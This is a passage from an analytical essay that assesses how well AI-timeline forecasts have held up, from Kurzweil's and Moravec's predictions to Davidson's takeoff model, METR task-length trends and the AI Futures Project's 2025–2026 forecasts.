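
### Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil has claimed that 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, were right or nearly right. Outside reviewers have found far fewer. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) recruited nine volunteers to judge 172 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers rated 30% true and 57% false.

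When Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019, about half of the ratings were "false" and only 12% were "true". *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022) recalculated the results for each prediction. "True" was the most common rating for 14 of the 105, but only three had an average rating that rounded to "true". The share of true predictions is therefore 3% to 13%, depending on the method.

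The software engineer Dan Luu, in *futurist predictions*, checked the list behind Kurzweil's 86% claim and found 7% accuracy. Luu grades each prediction as written, including its date. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* objects that a prediction for 2010 that comes true in 2011 is much less wrong than one that never comes true. That's fair for AI timelines, where an error of a year or two hardly matters, but it can't explain the whole gap between 7% and 86%. Armstrong's more forgiving scale also gave much lower figures than Kurzweil's.

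A low score doesn't show a lack of skill unless we know how well other people would have done. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance because the predictions were so specific. Karnofsky reviewed the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022) and reached a similarly mild verdict, though he admitted that no clear standard exists. A commenter on Armstrong's review added that related predictions can inflate or deflate a score. For example, a thousand predictions about computer speed made a minute apart would nearly all succeed or fail together.

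Luu traces many of Kurzweil's errors to a habit of assuming that growth would continue or accelerate and rounding numbers up to fit. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year per year. The actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He also expected computers to improve at an accelerating rate, though Luu recalls that undergraduate courses were already teaching that the existing way of making chips faster would soon stop working. This error matters for his AI forecast, which used the same accelerating curve.

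Kurzweil's date of 2029 is therefore one of several hundred predictions, and most of those made twenty years ahead did badly. It has become the famous one partly because it still looks good. He has at least kept to it, while quietly moving others. Luu notes that he has pushed back the date when life expectancy will start rising by more than a year per year.

Critics also benefit from selective memory. The physicist Michio Kaku called Kurzweil's predictions preposterous in a 1997 book, but Luu scored the predictions in the first part of that book at 3% accuracy. Bryan Caplan, who took the other side of Yudkowsky's bet on the end of the world, has won 23 bets out of 23, mostly by betting against unlikely claims. Luu points out that this strategy can never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Somebody who announced every January since 1956 that AGI would not arrive that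 year would have been correct roughly seventy times, but the same method would give no warning of the year it does arrive. Anyone who credits Yudkowsky for doubting Cotra's date should also count his own failed forecast for 2020.

### When the steps came true too

Defenders of Moravec and Legg can reply that the two forecasters did more than name a year. They also explained why AI would arrive and what would happen first, and a lucky guesser is unlikely to get all of that right. Luu makes the same point about the programmer Steve Yegge, whose predictions often came true for the reasons he gave. Luu considers this much better evidence of skill than winning a series of coin flips. Sohn's forecast about jeans, by contrast, was correct but had a poor reason behind it.

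A correct forecast of an intermediate step is weak evidence for a method if people without a sound method would often have got it right too. Suppose forecasters with a sound method predict hardware correctly 80% of the time, and those without one do so 70% of the time. A correct hardware forecast then raises the probability that the method is sound from 10% to only 11%. If the step were harder, and the two groups got it right 50% and 5% of the time, a correct forecast would raise that probability from 10% to 53%.

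The table compares the hardware forecasts with the less obvious step, how the hardware would lead to intelligence.

| Forecaster | Hardware | From hardware to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 targets reached early | Expected household robots at lizard level by 2010, then a huge robot industry; neither came on time |
| Bostrom | Supercomputer targets reached on time | Expected researchers to copy the brain's principles, known by about 2012; they did not |
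| Kurzweil | $1,000 target missed by a factor of at least 15 | Expected wide use of neural networks and genetic algorithms; only the first became central to AI |
| Legg | Supercomputer target reached two years late | Expected powerful learned networks within ten years; they came, by a different technique |

The hardware forecasts did better, but they are weak evidence of who understood AI, since de Garis also got the speed he wanted. One commenter on Armstrong's review noticed that Kurzweil had done worst on hardware and biology and much better on software such as speech recognition and machine translation, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a compute-based forecaster. If the software arrived without the hardware that was supposed to make it possible, his calculation doesn't explain why he was right.

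Bostrom could end up with an accurate date despite being wrong about the method. He thought backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's connections after each error, worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He saw more promise in learning rules closer to the brain's. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of connections, and the AI boom depends on it.

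Legg comes out best on the second step, although his "proto-AGI" was late.

Moravec deserves credit for the broader claim that AI needed much more computing power, which many AI researchers rejected. He told Hanson that John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, and others had not believed it and had taught generations of students the same view. When Duch objected that speed was only a small part of the problem, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, he said, while AI researchers' computers had fallen short of the brain by a factor of a hundred million. His claim was contested in 1998 and has held up well, but it isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Moravec moved his own forecast from 2020 to 2040 within about a year without changing his mind about the importance of scale.

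## How far can today's compute-based timeline models be trusted?

Forecasters now publish much more that others can check early on than Moravec did. They release their models, predict test scores and revenues a year or two ahead, and grade their predictions afterwards. Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept the compute requirement from Bio Anchors and added AI that speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, dropped the comparison with brains and instead extrapolates from what AI can already do. Both changes were sensible, but each model still relies on a guessed number.

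### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. His model repeats four steps:

1. Multiply the quality of software, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars spent. This gives the effective compute of the largest training run.
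2. Convert effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do.
3. Add the AI's work to people's work in software research, chip design and the wider economy.
4. Work out how much faster software, chips and spending now grow, and start again.

In the third step, AI that automates a share x of the tasks raises output by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − x), because people can concentrate on the rest. With unlimited copies of the AI, Davidson's best guess for the maximum is the cube of that number. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. With his best guesses for every input, going from 20% to 100% of the tasks takes five years with the loop, instead of about twelve without it.

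The loop and higher spending limits together brought the median date for AGI forward to 2043. Davidson took his compute requirement, with a median of 10^36 FLOP, from Bio Anchors. He also kept that report's slow rate of algorithmic progress, although he noted that most measurements in particular fields were faster and estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Crox's audit later found that the faster measurements were more accurate.

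The model also requires an estimate of how much AI can do at lower levels of compute. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of tasks would take 10^32 FLOP, ten thousand times less than automating all of them, and thought the ratio could be anything from ten to a hundred million. He based this partly on human data, which suggested that a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120. He called this "extrapolating heroically". He also compared GPT-2 with GPT-3 and guessed how many more improvements of that size would be needed.

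If effective compute has grown about tenfold a year since GPT-3, it is now around 10^30 FLOP, a hundredth of what Davidson estimates AI needs to do 20% of cognitive tasks. Nobody has measured what share of cognitive work AI can do today, so it is hard to say whether his estimate is too high. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers try other values.

### Tasks measured in hours

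*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The forecasting model published with it relied partly on METR's measure of task length.

To get this measure, METR times skilled people on software tasks that take anywhere from seconds to many hours, then has an AI attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

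Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Forecasters often use a stricter version, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, not how long the AI takes. An AI with a horizon of eight hours can't necessarily do everything a person does in a working day, since METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software work.

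*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete as about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that models might reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but they fell short despite this fast growth.

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose the task length at which AI can replace programmers, because the data don't establish one. The table shows how many months AI would take to progress from reliably doing one-hour tasks to reliably doing longer ones, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

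| Length required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 30 | 41 | 22 |
| One year | 44 | 60 | 27 |
| Three years | 50 | 69 | 29 |
| One hundred years | 70 | 97 | 34 |
| Unlimited | never | never | 40 |

With steady doubling at the faster rate, raising the requirement from a month to a century adds only a little over three years. The last column is more troubling because the date depends mostly on the assumed acceleration and hardly on where the AI started. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so the AI reaches an unlimited horizon in 40 months.

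Many runs of the *AI 2027* model assumed this kind of acceleration, and the blogger titotal criticized the assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The assumption isn't absurd, since a worker who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one. But the data covered too short a period and were too noisy to show how fast the doubling time would shrink, or whether it would shrink at all. titotal also objected that the story's appendices and code made it look like a rigorous forecast, when none of its authors had 2027 as their median forecast.

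Lifland and Kokotajlo have accepted part of this criticism. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they acknowledge that a graph they had shared of the task-length forecast was drawn wrongly. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the team's most likely single year and that their medians were later. Alexander, a co-author, had already suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended the scenario's detail by arguing that vague stories are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to test. That is a good reason to write a scenario, but it doesn't make the model behind it more reliable.

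The project's forecasters also disagreed with each other. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. This was partly because it thought companies might put commercial success ahead of automating research.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach leaves the forecaster a similar choice, which is whether the AI must imitate a page, a scientific paper or a book. It estimates how much compute a model needs before a judge can't tell its writing from a person's over a passage of a given length. Scaling laws show how quickly the model's error approaches its minimum, and the judge needs a longer passage as the remaining error shrinks. If that error falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is training compute, the compute required rises in proportion to K^(1/a), where K is the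 length of the passage. DeepMind's Chinchilla study implies that a is about 0.15, so a passage ten times as long requires roughly three million times as much compute, which would take more than six years at the recent growth rate of effective compute. With its default settings, the Direct Approach gave a median of 2033 when Epoch AI released it in 2023. Epoch AI's later GATE model converts effective compute into a share of automated tasks, as Davidson's model does, and calculates how much investors would choose to spend.

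### How much faster do programmers work?

The AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model used task lengths to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. It then projected growth in compute, labour and algorithms to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this model for having 33 inputs, one of which, the rate at which doublings of task length get easier, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight inputs and is easier to understand, but its date of about 2032 also depends on assumptions about how AI will automate research.

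By August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself described the task-length method as having "huge weaknesses", since it was unclear whether any finite length would be enough. It added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form:

months until the automated coder = d × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

U is the present speed-up, which Kokotajlo estimated at 2. U* is the speed-up at which the automated coder arrives, which he estimated at 20, and d is the time it takes for U − 1 to double, which he estimated at five months. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of a programmer's speed that comes from AI. With these estimates, the automated coder arrives in 21 months, or about May 2028. The full model also includes AI speeding up its own development, and with his inputs it gave October 2027.

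A third method fits the leading company's revenue to the ability of its models, then guesses what the leading company's revenue will be when the automated coder arrives. Readers objected that a company can sell more AI, or sign more deals with its own suppliers, without getting closer to replacing its programmers. One reader similarly objected that making programmers faster, by however much, doesn't show that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so the speed-up is a reasonable sign of how much remains. This is plausible for most programming, but the last few tasks that need a person could take much longer than average to automate.

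All three methods gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The methods also share one projection of effective compute, so a mistake in it would move all the dates together. Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging because he had chosen the inputs before calculating the results, but Lifland had seen results from the simple version before settling his own. The project admitted that its forecasters might have leaned toward their existing views without noticing, and Yudkowsky raised the same suspicion about Bio Anchors.

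Kokotajlo and Lifland also keep reaching different dates from nearly the same information. They choose different inputs for the model, but in a reply published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference outside it was a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland's intuition is that it will take longer. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that their dates had not moved closer, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

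### Early scores

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026 by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. Overall, the measurable predictions for 2025 had come true at about 65% of the predicted pace. The parts varied a good deal:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%.
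- Task lengths grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the faulty graph.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Compute grew mostly as predicted, except that no company seemed to have done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected test scores and data centres, while AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17% of the predicted level. This miss is serious because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. The forecasters explained that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025, so the speed-up only reached their original starting level by the end of the year. One of them also replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By August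 2026, the project put the overall pace at 70–90%.

The AI Digest ran a larger test, asking 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Cotra came third. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The forecasts were almost exactly right for a very hard mathematics test (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and a set of machine learning problems. They were 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test and 7 too high for SWE-bench Verified. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

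These forecasters did far better than the superforecasters of 2022, but they were not typical, since half of them already expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. A good score over one year also reveals little about longer forecasts. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasters who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they interpret those scores differently.

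The authors of *AI 2027* have changed their own dates more than once:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | AI takeover of research (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | Automated coder |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Automated coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

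According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecast dates moved earlier that April partly because of new data on task lengths. But Kokotajlo had also cut the task length he required from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In the steady-doubling calculation, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His reaction to the model may have been sound, but he lowered the target after seeing how close AI had come to it.

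### The surprise of November 2026

The last row of the table follows METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

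All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the earliest median among them was Kokotajlo's, at the end of 2028. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explained why a doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a much larger gain in labour productivity. Better algorithms supply only part of the progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Because easy discoveries also run out faster, she guessed that labour was now about ten times as productive. Replacing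 Kokotajlo's two with ten in the August formula shortens the wait for the automated coder from 21 months to about five.

The evidence for the doubling is less solid than these dates suggest. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If 80% of that smaller acceleration comes from AI, AI is speeding up progress only about 1.3 times. By Cotra's reasoning, a speedup of that size would require labour to be roughly three times as productive, and the August formula would give a wait of about 16 months. Most of METR's best evidence is secret, so outsiders can't determine which figure is more accurate.

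Cotra explains that the published estimate comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for more complex work.

According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

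Lifland and colleagues tried to repair their model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But if fewer than 4% of the futures matched, that date comes from unusual combinations of inputs that the forecasters had thought unlikely in August. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, the date became later. Their simpler extrapolations gave fairly similar dates, between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several use the same evidence from Anthropic. The team could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong.

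### What moves the date

The table shows how sensitive the main methods are. The first three rows assume that effective compute is now 10^30 FLOP, needs to reach 10^36, and grows steadily with no help from AI. The remaining rows use the one-hour starting point and Kokotajlo's August estimates.

| Method | Input | Changed from | Changed to | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute required | Growth of physical compute | 3.6-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 1 year later |
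| Compute required | Gain from better methods | threefold a year | sixfold a year | 1.3 years earlier |
| Compute required | Requirement | 10^36 FLOP | 10^32 FLOP | 3.9 years earlier |
| Task length | Doubling time | 4 months | 5.5 months | 1.4 years later |
| Task length | Length required | 1 year | 100 years | 2.2 years later |
| Programmer speed-up | Present speed-up | 2 | 1.04 | 1.9 years later |
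| Programmer speed-up | Speed-up required | 20 | 32 | 4 months later |

Chip sales and prices are the best-measured inputs, and an error in them now moves the forecast date by about a year. The size of the largest training run was once almost as easy to estimate, but companies have become secretive about it. The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain by a factor of about three, which matters less than it did in Cotra's forecast because the remaining gap is smaller.

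In the first two methods, the compute that AGI will need is still a guess. The programmer speed-up method mostly avoids this problem, since it hardly matters whether the automated coder needs a speed-up of 20 or 32, but it needs an accurate figure for today's speed-up. One METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in April, and they may well have exaggerated. The formula subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so the lowest and highest of these figures give results that differ by a factor of 75, which moves the forecast date by about two and a half years. Researchers can at least measure today's speed-up more accurately, unlike the compute that AGI will need.

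These models therefore deserve more trust than Moravec's or Cotra's about the next year or two, because they start closer to the target and their forecasters correct them often. But they don't justify confidence in a particular year. Kokotajlo's median moved more than a year later in 2025 and about two years earlier in 2026, and the events he was forecasting also differed in difficulty. This record doesn't support treating his latest date as accurate to within a year.

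The forecasts will also be hard to score if governments or companies slow AI down. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies slow down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecasters can reasonably say their condition was not met, and nobody will know whether the model was right.
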